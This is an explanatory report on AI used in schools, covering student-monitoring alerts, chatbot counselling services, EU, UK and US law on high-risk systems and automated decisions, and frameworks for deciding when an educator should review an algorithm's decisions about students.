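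The arrest of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in 2023 shows what can happen when adults respond to a student's words without considering the context. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican". When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight.

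The same chat included the teasing that explained the joke, but a state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so staff had little freedom to act on what they read. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the incident as a teachable moment.

A message can be ambiguous even when read with the rest of the chat. Tomas might have written "I can't do this any more" about chemistry, or because he was in danger. His form tutor knows him and could judge better, but if the alert comes at the weekend, the school can't wait until Monday to ask. Whoever is on call has to contact him or his family without the tutor's advice.

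Phoning a parent is usually the quickest way to get an adult to a student, but it can expose something the student has kept from the parent. In the documents that Vancouver accidentally released to the reporters, at least six students may have revealed to school officials that they were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. One gay teenager had written in an online diary about homophobic parents. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023. A counsellor who phones home can reduce this risk by saying she is worried about the student's safety without reading out what the student wrote.

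The technical design of alerts also involves this trade-off. Gaggle lets anyone with the link open its screenshots for 72 hours without logging in, because emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night. After that, viewers need a Gaggle account. The company introduced the time limit after Vancouver gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unprotected student documents.

Surveys suggest that outing and police contact happen in more than a few districts. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 13 per cent of students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, and 44 per cent of teachers said it had led to police contacting students. Education Week (2022) reported that 78 per cent of teachers in schools with monitoring said it had helped identify students for discipline, while 54 per cent said it had connected students with a counsellor,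 therapist or social worker.

These are percentages of respondents, so they don't measure how often an alert leads to discipline or a police visit. If 50 teachers at one school remember the same arrest, the survey counts 50 reports. District Administration reports that about a third of teachers in the 2023 survey knew of a student contacted by police, and four in ten did in schools that receive federal money for low-income students. Reports of police involvement fell again in the next survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), although discomfort with monitoring grew.

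Students who know about the software may also stop writing anything it could flag. The Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds. One student in Owasso was so worried about being called to the office that she stopped using her school laptop to look up questions about her period. A student who searches about suicide on a private phone may still find help, but the school will get no alert and may take the lack of alerts as a good sign.

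### Nights, weekends and holidays

A school that is open seven hours a day, 180 days a year, is closed for about 86 per cent of the year. Twelve of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied advertised round-the-clock monitoring, and ten offered to send alerts to named school staff after hours. Ten also had their own staff on call to support the school. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they contact the police after hours when they think it necessary.

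Some schools send the alerts straight to the police. In the 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 37 per cent of teachers at schools that monitor outside school hours said that police directly receive alerts from those times. RAND researchers wrote in an essay for TIME that many schools do this automatically at weekends and on holidays. When school staff are hardest to reach, an officer may therefore be the first person outside the company to read the message, or the first person at all if the company has no reviewers, and the student gets a less informed response than staff could give.

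RAND recommended that schools adopt a consistent process for responding to alerts, limit their reliance on police, and track outcomes and false positives, District Administration reported. For nights and weekends, this would mean a paid rota of counsellors with access to family phone numbers and students' support plans, which neighbouring districts could share. The counsellor on duty still might not know Tomas, but she could ring his mother and ask who was using the laptop. Schools that can't staff a rota should tell families which hours nobody covers, so they don't assume an adult is always reading the alerts.

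### Chatbots with a person behind them

Some schools offer students a chatbot to talk to, partly because they lack counsellors. YPulse's *A human-AI texting service is attempting to fill the void* (2025) cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that 17 per cent of American high schools have no counsellor.

Sonny, a texting service from the company Sonar Mental Health, uses an AI model to suggest each reply. Staff with backgrounds in psychology, social work and crisis lines can edit the suggestion or write their own. In early 2025 the company said that six people were monitoring chats for more than 4,500 students in nine districts, according to Kowatek's *This mental health chatbot aims to fill the counseling gap*. That is more than 750 students per person, though only some students will be texting at any moment.

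According to YPulse, Sonar monitors 15 to 25 chats at a time. If one person handles 20 and each student writes every two minutes, ten messages arrive every minute, leaving six seconds to read each one and check the reply. At that pace, a reviewer would probably approve most suggestions unread. The load would be reasonable if the whole team shared the 20 chats, but six people working 40 hours a week each could keep only one or two people on duty around the clock. The service's hours therefore matter as much as the number of students.

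It's also unclear how much the staff control. In Kowatek's account, people are responsible for every message, which would keep a human in the loop. MedTech Spectrum's *Sonar Mental Health Secures $2.4M Pre-Seed Funding* describes supporters who monitor conversations and intervene in high-risk situations, which sounds more like a human on the loop. A school should ask which arrangement it is buying, since a missed warning has very different consequences in each.

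*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a more explicit procedure for Alongside, another chatbot for schools. A model screens everything a student types for signs of self-harm, violence, abuse or harassment. If it detects any, the chatbot asks the student whether they are at risk of serious harm. A student who confirms a severe problem answers questions about how serious it is and gets directions to a crisis line and help with a safety plan. The software also notifies school staff automatically. If the student says they are not at risk, a member of the company's clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours.

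This means a student who admits to being in danger triggers an immediate alert without anyone's approval, which makes sense when a delay could be fatal. The process is weaker when a student denies being in danger. Many will be telling the truth because their message was a joke or a song lyric. Others will deny it because they're afraid of what the school will do, and a day may pass before a person reads their chat. The company could shorten that wait for the most alarming messages without alerting the school about every lyric.

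There's little evidence that either service improves students' mental health. LEAP Innovations' *EDInnovators Collective Spotlight* reports that 20 per cent of students in Marysville's schools consistently use Sonar's service. That shows students are willing to text it, but not that they feel better or that staff catch emergencies. The published study of Alongside compares students before and after they used it. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, so many would improve over the following weeks without any app. A trial that gave some schools the chatbot a term earlier than others could distinguish its effect from that improvement.

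### What a district could demand before it buys

School boards often approve monitoring contracts with little discussion. IndyStar found that the board in Pike Township, Indiana, spent 47 seconds on 13 vendor agreements, including one for monitoring. In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* proposed using purchasing rules to require closer scrutiny. The paper, by J.B. Branch, classifies systems that monitor students' mental health as high-risk.

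Branch makes six recommendations to states and the federal Department of Education. States would set purchasing rules with a checklist and standard contract clauses, and require an algorithmic impact assessment before a district uses a high-risk system. They would ban or strictly limit predictive policing tools in schools, and require districts to monitor performance and respond to incidents. Districts would also get technical help and training for their leaders.

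In the impact assessment, a district would publish the system's purpose, data, error rates, safeguards and appeal process for families. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026) proposes a similar assessment, but for tools that interact directly with students in lessons, so it may not cover software that scans their accounts in the background.

Annual reports would then cover false alarms, missed cases, overrides and differences between groups of students. With such reports, parents in Lawrence would have had the false-alarm figures without a journalist's records request. Missed cases are harder to count, because a school may never learn about them. It could start by listing every student in crisis it heard about from a friend, teacher or parent, and checking how many the software had flagged.

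After a serious failure, such as a large data breach or a false alert that brings in the police, the district would have to notify affected families within a set time, such as 48 to 72 hours. It would also investigate the cause with the vendor and suspend the system if necessary. Permission to use any system would expire after three years unless the district could show that the system was accurate and beneficial. This might finally give vendors of self-harm monitoring a commercial reason to pay for independent trials.

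The proposals are less clear about who should review an alert late at night. Branch would allow data analytics for safety planning and student support only if trained personnel review every output and no adverse action is based on the AI alone. A company reviewer who has never met the student could satisfy the training requirement, and a district could argue that a welfare check isn't an adverse action because it is meant to help. States that adopt the proposals could close both gaps by requiring someone with access to the student's school record to review an alert before it goes to the police, unless the danger is immediate and nobody at the school can be reached.

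## What does the law require?

Several laws already restrict what schools may do with AI, though the purchasing rules that Branch proposed for student monitoring are not among them. The European Union's AI Act regulates software according to its intended use. American special education law regulates schools' decisions, whatever tools they used to reach them. Data protection law in Europe and Britain has rules for significant decisions that software makes about people with little or no human involvement, so whether those rules apply can depend on the quality of an educator's review.

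### Oversight duties in the EU

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others, which it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses, including four in education: deciding who gets into an institution or programme, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education a student should receive or can access, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests.

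The company that develops a system or puts it on the market is the provider. The organisation that uses it, such as Nora's school, is the deployer. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee. If the school's early warning system were high-risk, the vendor would have to enable the head of year to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

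- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A red label with no explanation and no way to dismiss it would fall short on at least two of these. Green found that automation bias persists even after training, so the duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds.

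As a deployer, the school has its own duties under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the conditions that researchers consider necessary for effective oversight, but they don't mention time. "Support" arguably includes it, since a head of year with three minutes per case isn't well supported.

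Neither article requires an educator to approve each decision about a student. Article 14 has such a rule only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities. A high-risk system in a school could therefore run with a human on the loop. A school that wants an educator in the loop has to set that requirement itself or find it in another law.

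Under the Act, a school must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If such a decision seriously affects a student, the student has the right to ask the school to explain what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision.

### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III.

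One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows an official European standard, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so a vendor designing an override button still has no official standard for human oversight.

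Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the new date is fixed and doesn't depend on when the standards appear. It adds that a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private school that buys an early warning system in 2026 could therefore use it for years without the new duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change, and the original Act gave them until 2 August 2030.

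### Which school systems are high-risk?

People can disagree about what the four education uses cover, since almost anything a school does might affect a student's level of education. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its interpretation in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The table gives some of the guidelines' examples.

| System | Class in the draft | Reason |
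|---|---|---|
| Dashboard that tracks engagement and gives teachers insights | Generally not high-risk | It supports learning and makes no final decision |
| Learning assistant whose reports teachers use in final grades | High-risk | It affects a formal evaluation |
| Tool that recommends a special education placement and level of support | High-risk | It assesses the education a student should receive |
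| Tool that decides scholarship eligibility from family finances | High-risk | It determines access to education |
| Tool that suggests courses to a student from her own stated interests | Not high-risk | The student uses it for her own choice |
| Tool that drafts questions for an educator to ask before assessing a student | Exempt | It only prepares for the assessment |

On this reading, the software that labelled Nora "low engagement" would usually fall outside the oversight duties, despite the doubts about what such a label measures. But the exclusion depends on what the software is for. If the vendor sold it as a way to decide which students move to a lower set, it would be assessing the level of education they should receive.

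The European Commission reasons that involving a person doesn't change an AI system's risk class, because the class depends on what the system is for. For example, it treats a tool that recommends special education placements as high-risk even though teachers can override it, because a bad recommendation could misclassify a student and harm her prospects. A vendor therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by pointing out that its software only advises. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about employment decisions.

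A provider can claim an exemption if its system has only a minor role. The system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare material for an assessment. Sorting applications by school year is procedural, unlike scoring them. The amount of human involvement can help show that the system's role is minor, but the provider makes this judgment itself and could understate that role.

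A system whose use is listed in Annex III can't be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance or behaviour. A risk score of 0.34 is such a prediction. Profiling doesn't make a system high-risk unless its use is listed in Annex III.

The Commission also tries to stop vendors from splitting up a system to avoid the rules. If an engagement detector feeds a risk score, the score feeds a ranking, and together they materially influence a decision about a student, the Commission treats all three as one system.

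Another gap arises when a school uses a product for a purpose its vendor never intended. Article 25 of the Act partly closes this gap by making anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk take on the provider's legal duties. For example, a college that started using engagement labels to decide scholarships could take on those duties.

As of 4 December 2026, the European Commission had not published an adopted version of these guidelines. In September, its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as a draft, with a consultation that had been due to close on 23 July. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. That version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm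 Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it.

The Commission's March 2026 guidelines for educators are also non-binding, but a school can draw on them for staff training or its own AI policy.

### Does a tutoring system count?

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks students for 50 weekly tutoring places. None of the Commission's education examples matches this system, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

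The best argument for treating it as high-risk comes from the Commission's discussion of levels of education, whose examples include a system that recommends extra reading and writing support for a student with dyslexia. The special education tool in the table also recommends how much support a student needs. And the Act covers systems that assign students to particular programmes within a school, which could include a tutoring programme that replaces ordinary lessons for a term.

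However, a student who gets an extra hour of algebra stays in the same year, course and set, so it is hard to call that a different level of education. The Commission also leaves adaptive learning software outside the high-risk class, although such software continually selects which students get extra practice.

Another part of Annex III covers public authorities that use AI to decide who receives essential public services. The Commission's examples include a system that decides how to share out limited hours of home care, which is much like sharing out tutoring places. The Commission's illustrative list of essential services covers health care, social security and social services. It doesn't mention schooling, but a council's tutoring scheme for poor families might still count as one. The Commission would leave out a system that only identifies people in need of preventive care, provided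 nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

A system that recommends intensive individual support, the third tier in many schools, is probably high-risk, while one that reminds students about an open homework club probably isn't. A system that ranks students for the 50 scarce places falls somewhere between. Its vendor would be wise to treat it as high-risk, since the ranking profiles students and no exemption would be available. However, the extra paperwork might discourage a school from using a tool that finds students whom no adult has noticed.

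Software that monitors students for self-harm may face lighter duties than a scholarship calculator. The education category covers behaviour monitoring only during tests, and the Commission says it excludes software that alerts staff to bullying in corridors. Software that scans students' messages for signs of suicide also seems to be excluded for the same reason, unless another category, such as emergency call triage, covers it.

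### The ban on inferring emotions

Some engagement detectors are illegal in the EU even if an educator carefully reviews their output. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in educational institutions among the practices banned since February 2025. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500.

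Whether the ban applies depends on the kind of data a system uses. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Data from a face or voice clearly qualifies. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply the same definition to the ban and also treat data on how a person types as biometric.

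Suppose Tomas types "this is pointless" into his maths platform. Software that infers frustration from his typing rhythm or the force of his keystrokes is banned because it uses a behavioural characteristic, much as software that analysed his walk would. The ban doesn't cover software that infers the same frustration from his words, because what he wrote isn't biometric data.

This distinction has little to do with accuracy. A student's face is an unreliable guide to their emotions, but a language model can also misread a sarcastic message. The ban does protect students from monitoring they can hardly avoid, since choosing their words is much easier than controlling their faces for a whole lesson.

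Log-based detectors mostly fall outside the ban, because the number of hints a student requests isn't a bodily or behavioural characteristic in this sense. A detector that also used the milliseconds between keystrokes would be much riskier for the vendor. Calling the output "attention" wouldn't necessarily avoid the ban, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines list using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited practice. The guidelines allow eye tracking that only checks where a student looks during an online exam, since that doesn't infer an emotion.

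The law makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission interprets them narrowly. A clinician might use an emotion recognition device as part of a student's treatment. Safety means protecting life and health, and general monitoring of stress or wellbeing doesn't qualify. So a school can't put cameras in every classroom to detect sadness, even as part of a mental health programme. According to the Commission, a system that qualifies for an exception may still be high-risk, and it would then need human oversight.

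### When a score becomes a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to schools, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in a school, because a student may fear what will happen if she refuses. According to one of the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, such decisions should not concern children.

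Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a school can't stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated just by having someone sign it. The person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

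The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's protection. The bank could say that a person had made the decision, and the agency, the only one of the two that could explain the score, could claim that it had decided nothing.

If a college buys scores for hardship grants from an outside company and its officer refuses everyone who scores below 40, the company's score is probably the decision under the court's reasoning, even though the officer signs every letter. The college is in a much better legal position if the officer reads each application and often departs from the score.

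The judgment is harder to apply to Nora's school. It concerned a separate company and a contract, whereas a school often runs the software itself or hires a vendor to run it on its behalf. The court also didn't say what share of decisions must follow a score before someone "draws strongly" on it. In the earlier example, reviewers who dismissed 95 of 205 alerts were clearly deciding for themselves, and a reviewer who approved all 205 probably wasn't.

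The software alone determined that nobody would look at the cases of the 795 students below the threshold. Whether the law treats this as a decision probably depends on what the students lost. Data protection authorities consider decisions about access to education, such as university admission, significant enough for Article 22. Missing a conversation with a head of year almost certainly isn't significant enough, but exclusion from the only route to a bursary could be. A school would strengthen its case by letting teachers refer students directly and students apply for help themselves.

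Students can also ask how a score came about. The Court of Justice held in February 2025, in a case involving the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A complicated formula isn't enough. "The score fell because logins and attendance fell" is more useful to Nora's mother than a list of model weights, because she can then explain that Nora does her homework on paper.

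### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed these rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The new rules have applied since February 2026.

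This wording puts into the statute a test that the EU leaves mostly to guidelines and judges. Applying it to a ranked list of students means looking at how much of the decision the ranking had already settled. A counsellor who fills her twenty places by working down the list would have trouble showing that her involvement was meaningful, though she might succeed if she regularly skipped students or added others for reasons she could state.

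Britain also made automated decisions easier to use. EU law gives people a right not to be subject to them, with exceptions, while British law now allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data. A school that used a student's medical diagnosis in a fully automated decision about support would face tighter limits than one that used only the student's marks. This matters for students with special educational needs, because their files usually contain health information.

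Under EU and British data protection law, a decision that a person meaningfully reviews falls outside the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act makes human review one of its duties, but review doesn't change a system's risk class. A European university whose admissions officer really makes each decision could therefore satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR and still be using a high-risk system.

### Special education in the United States

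The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its clearest requirement for human decisions about support is in the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, which predates modern AI and doesn't mention it. The law requires a team of qualified professionals and the child's parent to determine whether the child has a disability that qualifies them for special education. A group that includes the parents then decides on the child's placement.

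The law also prohibits schools from relying on a single measure or assessment to decide whether a student is eligible or which programme is appropriate. Schools must use a variety of assessment tools and include information from parents. The tools must be technically sound, and schools must choose and use them in ways that don't discriminate by race or culture.

An American school can therefore give the team an AI recommendation, but the recommendation can't be the only basis for the decision. If Nora lived in Ohio and software suggested a learning disability, the team would still need other evidence, and her mother could mention the early shift before anyone decided. These requirements are stronger than the AI Act's oversight duty, which doesn't require a parent to take part or a team to make every decision.

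Meeting the letter of the law may not be enough to protect a student. A school could bring the team separate scores for engagement, risk and persistence, all based on the same login records. These would be closer to one measure than three, and a shared laptop would distort them all. A team that wants independent evidence needs something from outside the platform, such as a classroom observation or the student's written work.

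These protections cover special education but not most other help. Federal regulations don't count it as a special education evaluation when a teacher or specialist screens students to choose suitable teaching strategies. Ordinary tutoring doesn't need a team decision either. So the law would govern whether Nora enters special education, but her school could rank students for algebra sessions by any method that discrimination law allows.

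Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, parents can also inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can request a hearing. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. The procedure works best for factual errors, such as a wrongly recorded absence, and doesn't let families dispute a grade that a teacher recorded properly. A label such as "low engagement" falls between these cases, because a school may count a student's logins correctly but be wrong to describe them as low engagement.

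Neither the Department of Education's July 2025 AI guidance nor its April 2026 grant priority adds a requirement that an educator approve decisions. The Department withdrew older guidance in December 2026, but the special education and civil rights statutes stayed in force.

### Rules in the American states

State law is less settled. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about people, including admission to academic or vocational programmes, educational credentials, suspension and expulsion. Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how they used it, and in many cases let people opt out.

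California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Schools elsewhere could adopt this definition as a test for their own reviewers.

But the rules apply to larger for-profit businesses, so they can cover a commercial college but not a public school district. Tutoring doesn't clearly fall within their definition of an educational opportunity. The rules will therefore do little for most students whose schools use early warning systems.

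Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that classed decisions as "consequential" if they significantly affect educational enrolment or opportunity. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and attempts to rewrite it continued into 2026. A school or vendor there needs to check which version applies before relying on summaries of the original law.

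## Which decisions should wait for an educator, and where is review not enough?

The law leaves most everyday decisions about support to schools, so a cautious school could require an educator's approval for all of them. Diebold argued against doing that in *The Department of Education Shouldn’t Treat Human in the Loop*, published in 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Diebold objected that the U.S. Department of Education's recommendation could deny students help and preserve human bias.

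### The case against a person in every loop

Diebold uses the Department's own example of a robot vacuum to argue against its position. The owner of a robot vacuum decides where and how it cleans, and joining in would only get in its way. Teachers could likewise set up an AI tutor and leave it to run after school. If a person has to take part in everything the tutor does, a student with no parent or guardian around to help with homework gets no help.

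Such a rule would mainly harm the most disadvantaged students. A student whose parents know algebra, or can pay someone who does, loses little if the software stops when staff go home. In January 2026 the British government called access to tutoring "deeply unequal" as it announced AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year (Department for Education, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). Many of these children would otherwise have no tutor, so the software could be worse than a good teacher and still be worth having.

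AI support still has to be better than no support, and that isn't certain. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800. AI tools improved students' work while they had access, but results were mixed once students had to work without them. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that one AI tutor may have helped struggling middle-school students with maths, while an AI assistant for college students reduced their engagement and lowered their grades.

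A teacher who approved every hint might miss this problem, since each hint could look fine. She would be more likely to notice it if she tested every few weeks whether students could solve the problems without the tutor.

### What happened in Boston

Diebold's example of human bias is a plan to improve school busing in Boston, which she dates to 2018. Poorer and minority students were more likely to have early start times, and an algorithm would have distributed the good start times evenly across racial groups. She writes that the district scrapped its plans after a public outcry. Other accounts also describe the outcry but differ on some of what the district scrapped.

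A team at MIT built the algorithm to do two jobs, one of which was planning bus routes, and the district adopted its routes. The team's own paper, *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), reports that Boston took 50 buses off the road in 2017 and saved almost $5 million a year. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* adds that the district used the algorithm two years in a row.

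The other job was choosing start times for the city's 125 public schools. The School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind them in December 2017, but the district delayed the new times after protests, and K-12 Dive reported that they never took effect.

So Boston kept the routes but dropped the new start times, which were the part meant to make the system fairer. Most of the old times dated from 1990, when the district promised to rotate schools through early and late starts every five years, but it never did. By 2017, young children in richer neighbourhoods started later (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78).

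According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), 39 per cent of white students started school between 8 and 9 a.m., and they were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of each major racial group would have started in that slot. Diebold is right that people created the unfair schedule and that people's objections kept it in place.

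But the people who stopped the plan in Boston were governing the system, and nobody there was reviewing the algorithm's decisions one student at a time. The system needed governing because the algorithm scored each schedule on a weighted mix of aims, such as later starts for teenagers and lower costs, and policymakers set the weights. As Martin told Education Week (2019), the algorithm couldn't make a political decision.

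The 54 per cent may also make the plan look fairer than it was. The plan would have changed start times at 84 per cent of schools, moving some young children from 9.30 to 7.15. Most critics at the School Committee meeting seemed to come from wealthier areas, but the NAACP and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households are less able to rearrange their days. In the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent*, the parent of a child with complex medical needs complained that the district told its special education parents' council about the policy only two days before announcing the times.

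Consultation can also favour richer families. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to Boston's survey on start times, so a district that follows the responses will hear less from those families. A district should therefore have to justify keeping an old arrangement as carefully as adopting a new one. This applies to governing a system, and it doesn't settle whether a head of year should approve a decision about Nora.

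### Sorting decisions

One product can choose hints, send reminders and rank students for tutoring, so a school needs to sort decisions, not products. Five features matter: the stakes, whether the school can reverse the decision, how urgent it is, how many such decisions there are, and whether an educator knows something the system doesn't. A rough formula shows how they fit together. Review is worth its cost when:

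c × H − s × K > T + D

Here c is the share of decisions that the educator corrects and H is the harm each correction prevents. The educator also makes a share s of decisions worse, doing harm K each time. T is the cost of the educator's time per decision, and D is the harm done by waiting.

No school can give these terms exact values, but high stakes raise H, and so does a decision that is hard to undo, because the harm lasts. Urgency raises D. An educator who has talked to the student will have a higher c, while one who only rereads the same file may do as much harm as good. Volume matters because staff time is limited. The 68 hours that gave reviewers 20 minutes for each of 205 alerts would give them two minutes each for 2,000, and they would catch much less.

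Schools should review every consequential decision, however many there are. A school that can't review them all properly should make fewer of them or find more staff. The table shows how the test applies to six decisions.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Cost of waiting | What an educator might know | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a hint | A confusing minute | High, since the student is stuck now | Whether the student is about to give up | The system, with a teacher on the loop |
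| Sending a reminder | Usually annoyance | Some | What is happening at home | The system, unless staff have paused it |
| Offering tutoring | A wasted hour, some embarrassment | Weeks without help | What help would suit, and when | The system if there is room for everyone, otherwise an educator |
| Refusing tutoring | A student goes without help and nobody notices | Low, if other help continues | Needs that aren't on file | An educator |
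| Recommending special education | Possibly years in the wrong setting | Some | How the child works in class, and the family's account | Educators and parents together |
| Recording a student as unmotivated | Lower expectations that follow the student | None | Little that is reliable | Nobody |

Educators can use what they know about a student to pause automatic reminders, without having to approve each one. After Bella's father died, an automatic message about three missing assignments would have been cruel. A head of year can't check 300 reminders a week to catch one like that, but she can pause all messages to Bella in a few seconds when she hears the news.

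In special education decisions, software can help by collecting samples of a student's work and the dates of earlier support. It shouldn't recommend a decision until the people deciding have formed their own view, because they might otherwise start from its answer.

Nobody should record a student as unmotivated, because neither teachers' judgments of motivation nor models' predictions of it are accurate enough to check the other. The school can instead write "no homework handed in since 3 October". A parent could dispute that, and it would stop being true once the student handed something in.

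Urgency can outweigh everything else in the test. If a message suggests that a student is in immediate danger, the alert should reach a person without waiting for approval, and a person should decide how to respond.

### A framework built on risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a more formal method for any industry. They rate a system's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings in a grid to get a level of risk. For example, high influence and a medium consequence give medium-high risk. The highest risks need a "human in command", who keeps the main authority over the decision and uses the system only as support. Medium to medium-high risks need a human in the loop, and low to medium risks need a human on the loop.

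One of their examples is software that predicts which students will struggle. They rate its influence as high because it drives decisions about tutoring and counselling. They rate the consequence of errors as medium because a wrong prediction can demotivate or stigmatise a student. Based on these ratings, the software needs a human in the loop. Counsellors or teachers would discuss the prediction with the student and check it against what they know, such as a recent personal problem, before acting.

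That matches the table's answer for refusing tutoring. But Kandikatla and Radeljić give the whole system one rating, so a routine offer of an extra hour of tutoring would need the same approval as a refusal. Their definition of risk depends on the specific question a system helps to answer, so a school could use that definition to rate each decision separately.

Even then, choosing a hint is medium risk (high influence, low consequence), and the framework assigns medium risk to both kinds of oversight. It therefore doesn't make clear which kind the after-school tutor needs, and that is the case where Diebold's objection is strongest. The framework also lacks a category for decisions that nobody should make. The decision to record a student as unmotivated, for example, would probably go to a human in command, who could still approve it.

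Their rating of influence is a useful addition to the five features, provided a school measures it by what staff do. The rating would be high for the counsellor who simply works down a ranked list.

### Automatic offers, human refusals

The table treats offering tutoring differently from refusing it, which suggests the rule that a system may offer help automatically, but only an educator may refuse or withdraw it.

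The rule makes sense because a student can decline an offer of help she doesn't need, but if she is wrongly refused, she goes without help and may never learn that she was considered. The rule also answers much of Diebold's objection, since students can get help even when nobody is on duty.

Decisions to withdraw support should also wait for an educator. If tutoring works, Nora's risk score may drop below 0.30, and a system that ended support at that threshold would then stop the tutoring that lowered her score. Nevada's funding formula has a similar flaw.

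The rule runs into trouble when places are scarce. Suppose the system has flagged 205 students and the school has 50 tutoring places. Software that offers them to the 50 students with the highest scores has also turned away the other 155, though no educator refused anyone. Every offer now displaces somebody:

net gain = benefit to the student who gets the place − benefit to the student who would otherwise have had it

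A needless offer does little harm when there is room for everyone, because the second term is zero, but it can do a lot of harm when places are limited. In the earlier example, tutoring cut the risk of failing by 2 points for students who rarely came to school and by 20 points for students who had fallen behind in algebra. Giving a place to a student from the first group instead of the second therefore reduces the benefit by 18 points.

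Inviting all 205 students and taking the first 50 replies would technically follow the rule, but it would favour families who read their email at lunchtime. Nora could miss out because her mother is at work then.

A better version applies the rule only to help that doesn't run out, such as practice software or a homework club with spare seats. For the 50 places, an educator would first work out which students could use the tutoring. If more than 50 could, the school might draw lots among those with similar needs. A lottery is fairer than a ranking that only looks precise, and comparing students who won places with those who didn't would show whether the tutoring works. The review would take 68 hours, which is reasonable for allocating 500 hours of tutoring (ten per place).

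The school should also hold some places back, because a form tutor may discover in week three that a student needs one. If each place provides an hour of support a week, keeping ten of the 50 places empty for the first three weeks of a ten-week term wastes 30 of the 500 hours, or 6 per cent.

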